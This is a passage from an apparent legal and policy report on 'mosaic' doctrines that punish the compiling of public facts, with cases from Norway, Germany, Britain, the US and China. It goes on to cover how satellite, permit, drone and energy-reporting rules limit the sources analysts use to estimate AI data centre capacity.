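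The prosecution relied on what Norwegians called the "pieces of the puzzle" principle, or jigsaw doctrine. This was a version of the mosaic theory that the state could use to prosecute people for compiling information, not just to withhold its own documents. Norwegian courts had already accepted this argument against Soviet spies in 1954 and 1968. Gleditsch and Wilkes, however, had published their findings openly, and the prosecution didn't accuse them of working for a foreign power. Gleditsch said that the Soviet Union had known about the stations for years and that only Norwegians still didn't know about them.

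In 1981 Oslo City Court convicted both men and gave them suspended six-month prison sentences. Gleditsch later wrote that they were also fined. Both sides appealed, and in 1982 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Two of its five judges wanted the men to go to prison.

As well as reading the telephone book, the two men had photographed and sketched antennas at sites where signs warned that a 1914 law on military secrets applied. The case is often described as a conviction for the reading alone. Gleditsch admitted to Waage that he had never bothered to read the 1914 law. He thought that breaking it would not normally have led to a severe punishment, but that it strengthened the prosecution's case by making one of the men's sources illegal. The trial therefore doesn't show what would have happened if they had obtained every piece lawfully.

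The doctrine survived the Cold War. *Rikets sikkerhet* (2003), a report on national security law by Norway's Penal Code Commission (Straffelovkommisjonen), stated as settled law that facts from open sources could together form a secret if combining them gave insight into something otherwise secret. The information also had to be correct, so an analyst could in principle defend a compilation by proving that it was wrong. Its disclosure also had to harm Norway's own security, not just an ally's.

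The 1914 law went further in some respects. Straffelovkommisjonen explained that it covered people who gathered information that was not secret, if an enemy might find it useful in a war and the circumstances did not suggest a legitimate purpose. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that the collector wanted to help the enemy. The maximum sentence was a year in prison. The Supreme Court had also held that a photograph could be illegal under the law because of what it showed in combination with other information.

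The commission recommended repealing the 1914 law, and Norway's new penal code took effect in 2015. The commission's report is therefore good evidence of how long the jigsaw doctrine lasted, but weaker evidence of how a Norwegian court would treat it now. Official attitudes to Gleditsch changed more clearly. In 2009 the Research Council of Norway gave him its prize for outstanding research, and the citation mentioned his work on the intelligence services.

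### Germany gives up its mosaic doctrine

German courts developed a similar rule, the *Mosaiktheorie*, well before the Second World War. Someone who systematically collected facts from newspapers and other open sources could be guilty of treason if the resulting picture was new and its disclosure would endanger the country. The Federal Court of Justice, West Germany's highest criminal court, kept the doctrine after the war.

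The mosaic doctrine was most dangerous for journalists, because their work is largely putting scattered facts together. In October 1962 the news magazine Der Spiegel reported that a NATO exercise had exposed serious weaknesses in West Germany's defences. Police occupied its offices and arrested several of its staff, including the publisher, Rudolf Augstein, who spent 103 days in custody. The magazine argued that much of the article had already appeared elsewhere, but under the doctrine that was not a complete defence.

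The arrests caused protests across the country and forced the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, out of office. In 1965 the Federal Court of Justice refused to put Augstein and the article's main author, Conrad Ahlers, on trial because the evidence was too weak. In 1966 the Federal Constitutional Court split four to four on whether the search of the offices had been lawful, so the magazine lost its complaint, and neither court abolished the mosaic doctrine.

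In 1968, West Germany's parliament rewrote the law on treason so that compilations of public facts would largely no longer count as state secrets. Information now qualifies only if access is confined to a limited group of people and disclosure would threaten serious harm to the country's external security. A fact printed in a newspaper fails the first condition. German legal commentators still disagree about whether a conclusion can qualify when an expert is the first to draw it from public facts. The statute protects "findings" as well as facts, and for a short time only the expert knows the conclusion.

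Germany still punishes some people who compile public facts. It is an offence to work against Germany for a foreign intelligence service by supplying it with facts, objects or findings, even if the facts are not secret. An analyst who prepares an estimate of a German data centre's capacity for a foreign intelligence officer could face up to five years in prison, or more in a serious case. Publishing the same estimate would carry little risk under this law.

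### The ABC trial

British prosecutors tried a similar argument in 1978 and failed. The defendants were the journalists Crispin Aubrey and Duncan Campbell, and John Berry, a former soldier who had worked in signals intelligence. The press called it the ABC trial, after the initials of their surnames. Police had arrested the three men in February 1977 after the journalists interviewed Berry about his army work.

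Campbell also faced a charge of collecting information about defence communications sites. Over several years he had built a large archive from technical publications and his own observations of radio towers and other installations. The charge came under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1911, which Parliament had written for spies and which carried up to 14 years in prison. The section covered collecting any information that might be useful to an enemy, whether or not it was secret, if the collector's purpose was harmful to the state.

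The defence showed that much of what the prosecution called secret was available in published sources. The judge, Mr Justice Mars-Jones, called the use of section 1 oppressive, and the prosecution dropped those charges. The jury convicted all three men of lesser offences connected with the interview. Berry received a six-month suspended sentence, and the two journalists received conditional discharges.

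The judge's remarks did not establish that compiling public facts was lawful, so another prosecutor could have tried again. Parliament eventually replaced section 1 with the National Security Act 2023, under which the main espionage offence requires a link with a foreign power and a purpose harmful to the United Kingdom. The information must also be "protected", meaning that access to it is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, for the country's safety or interests. A prosecutor might argue that a detailed map of weak points in the power supply to British data centres meets the second part of that definition, even if every source is public. But an independent researcher who published the map would normally have no link to a foreign power.

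### How the American government classifies a compilation

The US government can classify a compilation of its own information even if each item is unclassified. The rule is in section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which governs the classification of national security information. President Obama signed the order in December 2009, and it was still in force in 2025. The compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's normal standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

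Suppose a government laboratory has a list of AI data centres and a list of electrical substations, both unclassified. An analyst joins them and finds that two of the largest sites depend on one poorly protected substation. An official could classify the combined list if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official could describe. The combination must reveal a new relationship, so merely putting both lists in one spreadsheet would not be enough. This requirement makes the rule narrower than the Norwegian doctrine appeared to be in practice.

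The order also protects outside compilers, because it lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's atlas of data centres could in principle be classified because the laboratory works for the government, but Epoch AI's database could not, even if it contained the same facts. If an intelligence agency paid Epoch to prepare a private version, that version could be classified, but Epoch would still own the database it had made independently.

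An analyst with a security clearance may not be free to publish a link between two sites and a substation, even if she found it in public records, when she knows the government has classified it. She will have signed an agreement to protect classified information, and her agency might require her to submit the work for review. A researcher without a clearance could publish the same finding. The main exception concerns nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts certain data no matter who produced them, as the government argued in the Progressive case of 1979.

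### Mosaics in freedom-of-information cases

Most American decisions about mosaics concern requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts information that is properly classified or protected by another law. The mosaic argument helps the government in these cases, unlike in Carpenter. An agency can argue for withholding a record that looks unimportant because a foreign intelligence service might combine it with others.

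In Halperin v. CIA (1980), Morton Halperin, a former government official, asked the CIA for details of its payments to private lawyers, but the agency refused to release their names and fees. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, comparing intelligence to a jigsaw puzzle in which a piece can be useful even if its importance isn't obvious. A lawyer's name might lead a foreign intelligence service to one of his other clients, and from there to a secret operation.

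The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in CIA v. Sims (1985), in which requesters sought the names of the scientists and institutions involved in a CIA research programme on mind control. The Court allowed the agency to withhold the names and explained that even its use of public sources might need protection. If a foreign government learned that the CIA subscribed to an obscure but publicly available technical journal from Eastern Europe, it could work out what the agency was interested in and make the journal less useful.

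After the attacks of September 2001, the government used the argument to justify withholding the names of more than 700 foreigners it had detained, saying that a complete list could show terrorist groups how the investigation was going. An appeals court in Washington accepted this by two votes to one in Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice (2003). The dissenting judge thought his colleagues had deferred too much to the government's vague explanations. In 2002, another appeals court had rejected a similar argument for closing deportation hearings to the public, partly because the argument had no obvious limit.

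David Pozen, who later became a law professor at Columbia University, set out the fullest criticism in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that adversaries do learn important things by combining harmless facts. But he objected that nobody can disprove an agency's prediction that a record will be combined with others in a harmful way. The agency need not identify the other pieces, because they may be secret or may not exist yet, and almost any record could become part of some future mosaic. An agency can therefore make the same claim to hide an embarrassing record as to protect a real secret. Courts had tended to defer to such claims, and Pozen wanted judges to examine them more closely.

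Judges know much less than intelligence officers about what an adversary already has, which is the usual argument for deferring to an agency. That justifies some deference, but not accepting a claim with no explanation. The agency could tell the judge privately which other facts it has in mind and what an adversary would learn from combining them. If it can't do that for a ten-year-old list of electricity bills, the judge has good reason to doubt that the list is dangerous.

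Even when the agency wins, the ruling only lets it withhold its own records. The CIA could keep its list of lawyers from Halperin, but the decision would not have stopped him from finding the same names in court records and publishing them.

### China

China's rules are broader than any of these, and they affect anyone who studies sites such as Huawei's campus at Horinger. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, contains an explicit mosaic rule. Article 36 requires officials to guard against leaks caused by aggregating or linking data, and requires state bodies and other organisations covered by the law to protect data that become a state secret once combined. The duty falls mainly on those who hold the data, but an outsider who combined the data could still face prosecution under other laws.

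One of those is the Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023. Espionage under the earlier version mainly concerned state secrets and "intelligence". The new version adds other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests", without defining that phrase. It covers obtaining them by theft, spying, purchase or bribery, or providing them unlawfully. A researcher who buys a list of server deliveries from a Chinese data broker could have trouble knowing in advance whether the law covers it.

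China's criminal code punishes people who obtain or unlawfully provide state secrets or intelligence for anyone abroad. The sentence is normally five to ten years, but can be life in especially serious cases. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as matters of national security and interests that are not yet public or that, under the relevant rules, should not be public. As written, this definition protects a reader of official notices unless a notice should not have been published, which the reader would usually have no way of knowing.

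Some past cases in China suggest that publication offered little protection. In 2000 a court in Xinjiang sentenced Rebiya Kadeer, a Uyghur businesswoman, to eight years in prison for providing intelligence abroad, after she had sent local newspapers to her husband in the United States. Song Yongyi, a librarian at an American college, was detained for several months in 1999 and 2000 after collecting old newspapers and other documents from the Cultural Revolution. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years for arranging the sale of a database of Chinese oil wells to an American consultancy. Officials reportedly classified the database only after the sale. Kadeer's case was plainly political, and state security trials are largely secret, so it is hard to say how often people who gather economic data are prosecuted in this way.

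China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to undergo a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. It also provides for liability if someone outside China handles data in a way that harms the country's national security. In 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies, and detained five Chinese employees. The city's statistics bureau later fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys for foreign clients without approval.

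The main effect on researchers abroad has been the loss of access to records. From April 2023, the academic database CNKI blocked many foreign universities from viewing dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The financial data company Wind cut off some foreign customers' access to parts of its corporate records. These restrictions make an estimate such as Epoch's for Horinger less certain, because researchers have fewer documents to compare with the satellite images.

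An analyst in London who reads a notice from the Horinger authorities faces little immediate danger. A Chinese assistant who visits the building, telephones the local planning office or buys a company file for her could be arrested, and the analyst herself takes a risk if she later travels to China. The safest approach is to use only records that are openly available from outside the country and to ask nobody inside it for more, although this rules out some of the best ways to check an estimate.

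### What decided the cases

The table compares the main cases in which someone outside the government gathered or passed on information. It omits the disputes over government records because nobody in them was accused of compiling anything.

| Case | Origin of the pieces | Recipient | What the whole added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heine, 1945 | Publications, letters, conversations | Germany, through cover addresses | A convenient survey of an industry | Espionage conviction reversed, agent conviction upheld |
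| Gorin, 1941 | Secret naval files | Soviet Union | A view of American counter-espionage | Convictions upheld |
| Gleditsch and Wilkes, 1982 | Directories, union records, technical literature, illegal photographs | The public | A map of a secret listening network | Suspended sentences upheld |
| Der Spiegel, 1965 | Published facts and confidential sources | The public | An assessment of the army's readiness | No trial |
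| Campbell's archive, 1978 | Publications and his own observations | No foreign power | A picture of military communications | Charge dropped |
| Xue Feng, 2010 | A commercial database | An American company | Details of oil wells across China | Eight years in prison |

Where the pieces came from explains more of these results than any other factor. Gorin lost because he had bought the contents of secret files, and the photographs hurt Gleditsch and Wilkes's defence. Courts in democracies have been reluctant to punish someone whose sources were all lawful, although Norway's doctrine allowed this and its courts had applied the doctrine to spies. Someone compiling data centre records therefore takes a much greater risk by adding one leaked floor plan than by adding a hundred more permits.

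Intent did not decide either case. The American statute required bad intent for a conviction, and the evidence allowed a jury to find that Heine was helping Germany prepare for a possible war. He still won on the espionage count because the information in his aircraft catalogue was not protected. Gleditsch lost, although he wanted a public debate about Norwegian defence policy.

Under laws that regulate a relationship instead of a type of information, liability can depend on who receives the compilation. US foreign-agent laws and Germany's law on foreign intelligence services can apply to someone who secretly compiles newspaper articles for another state. They do not apply to someone who publishes the same work, even though foreign governments can read it too. Edgar and Schmidt noted that publishing a secret usually damages security as much as handing it to a spy. However, publication warns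 the government, which can then change a contingency plan, though it can do little about something as fixed as the design of a weapons system. A data centre is closer to the weapons system. There is still good reason to treat publication more leniently, because voters can use a published report, while a spy's report helps only his employer.

The hardest of these facts for a court to judge is what the compilation added to the individual items. Hand treated Heine's arrangement of his material as a convenience, while the Norwegian courts saw the list of stations as a secret in its own right. The American classification order allows a compilation of unclassified items to be classified only if it reveals a new relationship that the individual items do not show. By that standard, a table that ranks data centres by capacity adds little if their capacities are already public, but a map showing that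 several of them share one gas pipeline could add a great deal. American espionage law, as Hand read it, would allow people outside the government to publish both.

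## Which rules already restrict the images and records that compilers use?

If a government would struggle to punish someone for combining public facts, it can instead control the sources by withholding images, permits or meter readings before they become public. Courts then don't have to decide what an analyst intended or whether her map revealed anything new.

Losing one signal usually delays an estimate or makes it less precise, but doesn't prevent it. The effect depends on which step of the estimate relied on that signal. If a county blacks out a tenant's name, the analyst can still count the cooling fans, though she will be less sure which chips are inside. If a satellite company withholds an image, she can still add up the generators listed in an air permit, but she won't know whether the building is running.

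### Satellite licences

Every commercial satellite operator based in the United States has needed a federal licence since 1992, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues the licences, which let the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons. The government has never formally used this power, known as "shutter control". An order would be hard to challenge as press censorship because it would go to a satellite operator, not a newspaper.

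New rules in 2020 narrowed the American government's power to issue shutter orders, which restrict satellite imaging. A restriction must now apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The rules also largely exempt satellites from these orders if operators outside the American licensing system, mostly foreign ones, already sell similar images. Restricting an American company achieves little when its customers can buy those images elsewhere.

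Congress had applied similar reasoning to Israel in a 1997 law that bars American companies from selling images of the country sharper than those available from foreign sources (Kruczek, 2026, *When Washington Closes the Shutter*). In practice, each pixel had to cover at least two metres of ground until 2020, when NOAA reduced the limit to 0.4 metres. By then, foreign companies had been selling images sharper than the two-metre limit for years.

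A limit on image resolution affects how well an analyst can measure cooling. At two metres per pixel, each 5.5-metre fan on Google's towers in Omaha would be almost three pixels wide, so an analyst might just be able to count the fans. The fans on air-cooled chillers are often only about a metre across, so they would not be visible at that resolution. At 0.4 metres per pixel, they would be two or three pixels wide.

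### Planet Labs and Vantor in 2026

Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the world's land once a day. On 6 March 2026, a week into the war with Iran, it began to delay new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within a week it had increased the delay to 14 days and expanded the area to include all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to attack allied troops and civilians.

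Planet had consulted experts inside and outside government about the restriction, but its spokesperson said at that stage that no government had required it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Vantor, formerly called Maxar, said the same about its own controls, which limited who could order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces were operating. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) noted that both companies had contracts with the US government, and that Vantor had restricted images of American bases for years.

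On 4 April Planet changed its restriction and its explanation for it. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the company would withhold images taken since 9 March until the conflict ended. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do this. Vantor said the government hadn't contacted it. Planet promised to release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest, and still described its compliance as voluntary. The Pentagon declined to say whether it had made a request, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

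Planet reopened part of its archive in the summer. It released roughly 250,000 images that showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. Restrictions stayed in place for most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's coverage. The release therefore showed much more of the damage from US and Israeli strikes than from Iranian strikes.

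Accounts from the autumn differ. In October the image reseller Apollo Mapping told its customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the areas it couldn't deliver had "shrunk significantly". In November *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that the restrictions had spread across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces aren't officially stationed. On 30 November *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (Euronews, 2026) still reported limits on imagery of Gaza and southern Lebanon. The reseller and the New York Times could both be right, because the reseller was describing recent weeks and the newspaper may have been describing the whole year.

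### Asking, buying and ordering

A shutter order is legally binding, and a company that ignores one risks its licence. The government has to respect the limits in the 2020 rules when it issues an order, and the company can in principle ask a court to review the decision. A request carries none of these consequences or protections. By making a request, the US government got an open-ended restriction on a whole region, which would have been difficult to defend in an order as covering the smallest area for the shortest period. CJR calls the restriction's scope and duration unprecedented.

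Government contracts make a government request harder to refuse. Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and grew by more than 50% in 2025. Planet mentioned a request in its messages to customers, but no threat. Officials may not need to threaten a company when they are its biggest customers.

The government has also used its money more directly to keep images from other buyers. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, an American military mapping agency bought exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite that could show details a metre across. Kruczek puts the initial price at more than $1.9 million. Reporters Without Borders called the deal "disguised censorship", but the satellite's owner was fulfilling a profitable contract, so there was no order to contest in court. Hundreds of commercial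 satellites are now in orbit, so the government could hardly repeat this.

Congress may turn satellite companies' dependence on the government into formal rules. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports the request and an objection from Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, that China could easily supply its own images of the same places.

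Critics doubt the stated purpose of the restrictions. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreed that adversaries shouldn't be able to aim weapons with commercial images, but told CJR that a two-week delay already prevented this. He suspected that officials were embarrassed by what the images had revealed. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that she thought the hold would affect the American public's understanding of the war more than the battlefield.

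Lair's argument is strong for aircraft and ships but weaker for a damaged radar station, because Iran could use a month-old picture to decide whether to strike again. But Iran had its own source of images, and CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any from an American company. The indefinite hold therefore seems to have hindered journalists much more than it hindered Iran.

Journalists also found ways around the restriction. Washington Post reporters took images that Iran published of its own strikes, laid them over older Planet images, and checked them against coarser ones from a European satellite. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. Ten of the structures didn't appear in Iran's images. Other newsrooms bought pictures from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each.

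### Did the restrictions cover AI data centres?

Planet's notices defined the restricted area by country, base and conflict zone, without singling out types of building, so it included data centres in the Gulf. Among them were the Amazon sites that Iranian drones damaged and the Khazna site in Ajman, where the Federation of American Scientists had checked the company's claims against images from 2025. An analyst who wanted to repeat that check with new Planet images in the spring of 2026 would have had to ask for an exception.

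A 14-day delay would hardly have affected her work, since data centres take many months to build. An indefinite hold matters much more, because it would leave her with the free European images, whose pixels are ten metres across. These show cleared ground and new roofs, but even one of Google's large fans is smaller than a pixel. She could still estimate when a building went up, but not how much heat its cooling equipment could remove or whether the fans were turning.

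Apollo Mapping also told customers that the no-delivery zones had reached "some places in Europe and North America". It didn't mention data centres or name the places, which may have been military bases. If such a zone covered a large American AI campus, analysts could still estimate the campus's power from permits and utility filings. A restriction on Huawei's campus at Horinger would hinder them more, because they have few public records for that site. American officials would also have less reason to want a restriction there.

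### Cameras and drones

Sections 795 to 797 of the US federal criminal code restrict pictures of "vital military and naval installations or equipment" that the president has designated for protection. Anyone who photographs or sketches them needs the commanding officer's permission. Taking the pictures from an aircraft is a separate offence, as is publishing or selling them. The maximum prison sentence is one year.

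President Truman's Executive Order 10104, from 1950, defines which sites and equipment are protected. It covers classified military installations and equipment, and commercial establishments that develop or make classified arms, equipment or designs for the armed forces. A data centre that trains a commercial chatbot falls outside this definition. Renting some servers to the Pentagon probably wouldn't change that, because storing military files isn't developing or making military equipment. The definition would be more likely to cover the site if a company built a classified targeting system there.

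A data centre's location could matter more in future. In 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to build data centres on land at five of its bases, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for the same purpose. Under the order, a building on a base is a protected installation only if the military has also classified the installation or equipment. The Atomic Energy Act has a similar photography offence for designated nuclear sites.

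Congress wrote these laws long before anyone sold satellite images, and the aircraft offence refers to flight in the air. The laws mainly affect people with cameras on the ground or in aeroplanes. Where they apply, an analyst loses the close-up view that helps her tell one kind of cooling unit from another. Epoch AI failed to make that distinction at Microsoft's site in Wisconsin.

Drones give a closer view, and a thermal camera can show which equipment is giving off heat. Under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, someone who flies a small drone for work or research normally needs a pilot's certificate and must keep the drone in sight and within 400 feet of the ground or a structure. The FAA also bans drones over many military bases and some other federal sites at the request of security agencies.

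In 2016 Congress told the FAA to let owners of sensitive sites apply for a ban on drone flights over them. The law lists energy facilities, oil refineries, chemical plants and amusement parks, along with a general category for other places that warrant protection. The FAA still hadn't proposed a rule by June 2025, when President Trump ordered it to publish one. Data centres aren't on the original list, so their owners would have to apply under the general category. An owner with a gas plant on the campus could more easily seek protection for the plant.

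Some states have gone further. Texas makes it an offence to fly a drone lower than 400 feet over a "critical infrastructure facility" without permission. The list of such facilities, which legislators expanded in 2017, includes power plants, electrical substations and telephone switching offices. A data centre doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, but its substation does if the owner has fenced it or put up warning signs. Federal rules generally keep drones below 400 feet, so an analyst has almost no lawful height at which to fly over such a substation.

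Texas separately makes it an offence to use a drone to photograph private property "with the intent to conduct surveillance". Its long list of exceptions includes one for academic research on behalf of a university. Epoch isn't a university, and the statute doesn't define surveillance, so it is unclear whether counting chillers at Abilene from a drone would be an offence. A federal appeals court upheld both Texas provisions in 2023. An analyst can avoid the question by buying a satellite image, which neither provision covers.

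### Permits and non-disclosure agreements

Developers often ask local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement before revealing who they are or how much electricity they want. The agreement binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't stop Epoch from publishing an estimate. A public body that signs usually still has to comply with open records law. But residents can't request records about a project they have never heard of, and officials who have signed won't tell them about it. The agreements therefore conceal projects most effectively before construction, when satellite images wouldn't reveal them either.

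Descriptions of SB 484, Florida's 2026 data centre law, conflict on whether it limits non-disclosure agreements. FSU College of Law's *Public Records and Data Center Development* says the law restricts agencies from signing them, while Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) reports that it doesn't ban them. Florida Phoenix is right, because the final text that both chambers passed, Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), has no clause on such agreements. The law school may have been describing an earlier version, since the House rewrote the bill at the end of the session.

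SB 484 makes a smaller change to Florida's confidentiality rules. Any company thinking of moving to Florida or expanding there can ask an economic development agency to keep its plans confidential for 12 months. Most companies can get another 12 months if they are still considering the move, but the new law denies this extension to data centre companies. The confidentiality ends early if the information comes out some other way.

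Another part of the law may produce a new public signal. A data centre with an expected peak load of at least 50 MW must go through a hearing before it can get a water permit. If it wants 100,000 gallons a day or more, its application must list its water sources and the amounts it uses and loses in cooling. Evaporating 100,000 gallons a day removes roughly 10 MW of heat, so an analyst could roughly estimate the site's average heat output from the cooling loss and use that to check her count of the cooling towers. This wouldn't work for a site with air-cooled chillers, which evaporate little or no water.

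A companion bill, Florida Senate's *CS/SB 1118* (2026), would have taken Florida in the other direction by creating a new exemption from public records law for a person's plans to locate a data centre. Florida requires legislators to put such exemptions in a separate bill. CS/SB 1118 passed its last committee 16 to 8 but died in March without a full Senate vote.

As introduced, the Kentucky General Assembly's SB 330, *An Act relating to data centers* (2026), would help compilers much more. It would stop public agencies from promising more secrecy than state law allows. Once an agency had issued a permit or signed a development agreement, the public could learn the data center's owner or operator, location, subsidies, water use, and projected and actual electricity demand, including peak load. Trade secrets and internal technical designs would stay confidential.

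Peak load is close to what analysts call facility power, so Kentucky would be publishing a figure that they now have to estimate. If a site declared a peak of 300 MW, an analyst who assumed a peak PUE of 1.2 could divide 300 by 1.2 to get 250 MW of IT power, without examining the site's cooling fans. The owner's name would then help her guess which chip the site uses.

South Dakota's House Bill 1246 is shorter, and stricter on secrecy. As introduced, South Dakota Legislature's *An Act to prohibit nondisclosure of certain agreements related to data centers* (2026) would forbid state and local bodies from making any agreement that requires confidentiality about building or locating a data centre. It would also make "an agreement under this section" a public record. The section only describes agreements that it bans, but the sponsor presumably meant all agreements about data centres. The bill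 wouldn't require anyone to record the site's peak load.

| Bill | Stage | Non-disclosure agreements | Effect on a capacity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida SB 484 | Law, mostly in force since July 2026 | No rule | Can delay finding a site and its owner by up to a year, but may add data on cooling water |
| Florida SB 1118 | Died in March 2026 | No rule in its official summary | Would have made planned sites harder to find |
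| Kentucky SB 330 | As introduced | Void where they go beyond state law | Would supply the owner and the facility power |
| South Dakota HB 1246 | As introduced | Banned | Would make sites easier to find, with no power figure |

American customs law also restricts shipping records at the source. It lets the public see the cargo lists of arriving ships, but an importer can ask the government to hide its name for two years at a time. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that the law doesn't require the release of aircraft cargo lists, and expensive chips and servers often travel by air. These limits make it harder to trace chips to an owner, and so to work out what is inside a building.

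### Europe's confidential energy reports

The European Union collects much of the data an outside analyst would want but keeps it secret. A 2023 revision of its Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report that capacity, along with electricity and water consumption. An operator would report a capacity of 80 MW directly, whereas Epoch would estimate it with a range of about 57 to 112 MW.

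Outsiders can see data centre figures only as national totals, because Article 5 of the European Commission's detailed rules, from March 2024, requires the Commission and national governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". The rules class this information as commercially sensitive, so a freedom of information request is likely to fail too.

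The confidentiality wording came from the industry. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that the Commission's draft of December 2023 provided only for the data to be "published in aggregated form". During the consultation, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same new article on confidentiality. The Commission added it almost word for word. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they had to keep the figures for individual sites secret.

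Ten legal scholars told the two reporters that the clause could break EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on access to environmental information. The convention lets authorities protect commercial secrets, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objected that the clause presumes everything is confidential, when officials should decide case by case. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, couldn't recall a comparable case in two decades.

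The scholars' objection to a blanket rule is persuasive, though it is not a court ruling. A single site's annual water consumption is unlikely to be a trade secret in every case, yet Article 5 doesn't let officials decide that it isn't one. But a case-by-case rule wouldn't necessarily make every figure public. The convention most strongly protects access to information about emissions, and a site's IT capacity is not an emission, so an operator might still be able to keep secret the number that interests compilers most.

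The European Commission said that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, and an official added that the final text reflected comments the Commission had received. According to people close to the matter, officials also feared that operators would stop reporting if the Commission published figures for each site. But only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by then, and the Commission considered only 80% of their data reliable. Keeping the figures confidential hasn't led to good compliance, though publishing them might have made it worse.

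In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that the Commission was then revising the rules and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact. The Commission also planned to publish sustainability scores for individual data centres, based on a handful of indicators. A score would help residents compare sites, but analysts couldn't calculate a site's capacity from it unless the Commission also published the underlying figures.

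### Energy reporting in the United States

American federal agencies have traditionally collected more energy data from power companies than from the buildings that use the power. The Energy Information Administration publishes the capacity of individual power plants as small as one megawatt. A gas plant that supplies a data centre may therefore appear in federal data even if the data centre's own consumption doesn't.

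In January 2024 the agency used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners, which run large computing sites, to report how much electricity each of their facilities consumed. An industry group and a mining company sued, a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and the agency agreed to drop it and destroy the data it had received. The lawsuit was mainly about the emergency procedure, so it doesn't rule out the government demanding such figures in the future.

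State proposals for reporting rules vary widely. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) lists 17 bills from 15 states as of March 2026, many of which cover electricity as well as water. California's AB 1577, as introduced, resembles the European system. Operators would report each site's address, installed IT capacity, energy consumption and PUE every month. The state would publish only anonymous totals, and neither the state nor a local authority could reveal a particular customer's energy consumption.

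Colorado's SB 26-102 would require operators of new data centres with a peak load above 30 MW to report their electricity and water consumption each year, and the state health department to compile and publish the information on its website. It is unclear from the bill's summary whether the website would show figures for each site. If it did, an analyst could divide a site's annual electricity consumption by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, to get its average power. A site that used 876,000 megawatt-hours, for example, would have averaged 100 MW. This average would give only a minimum for the site's peak capacity.

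Federal law requires secrecy for some information about the power grid. Since 2015 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has been able to designate "critical electric infrastructure information", which is then exempt from federal and state public records laws. The category covers detailed engineering and information about weak points, but not the general location of a facility. An analyst can therefore still find a substation and estimate its size from a photograph, but will have much more trouble learning how its failure would affect the data centres it supplies.

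Federal law keeps some air pollution records open. The Clean Air Act lets companies claim trade secrecy for much of what they tell regulators, but not for emissions data. Federal rules define emissions data to include the information needed to calculate how much pollution a site may emit. For a row of diesel generators, this probably covers their number and size, which analysts use to estimate a site's peak demand. A state would therefore probably need Congress to change the act before it could black out generator counts in its air permits.

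## Could a law forbid the compilation itself?

In October 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas asked a judge to block the release of records showing where data centres and cryptocurrency mines operate. It argued that the details could help terrorists, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Texas Sues To Stop Release Of Data Center Records* (2026). A ruling for the commission would keep its own records closed, but Cleanview could continue publishing locations it had found in air permits and tax documents. Stopping Cleanview would take a law against the compilation itself, and no American legislator seems to have proposed one.

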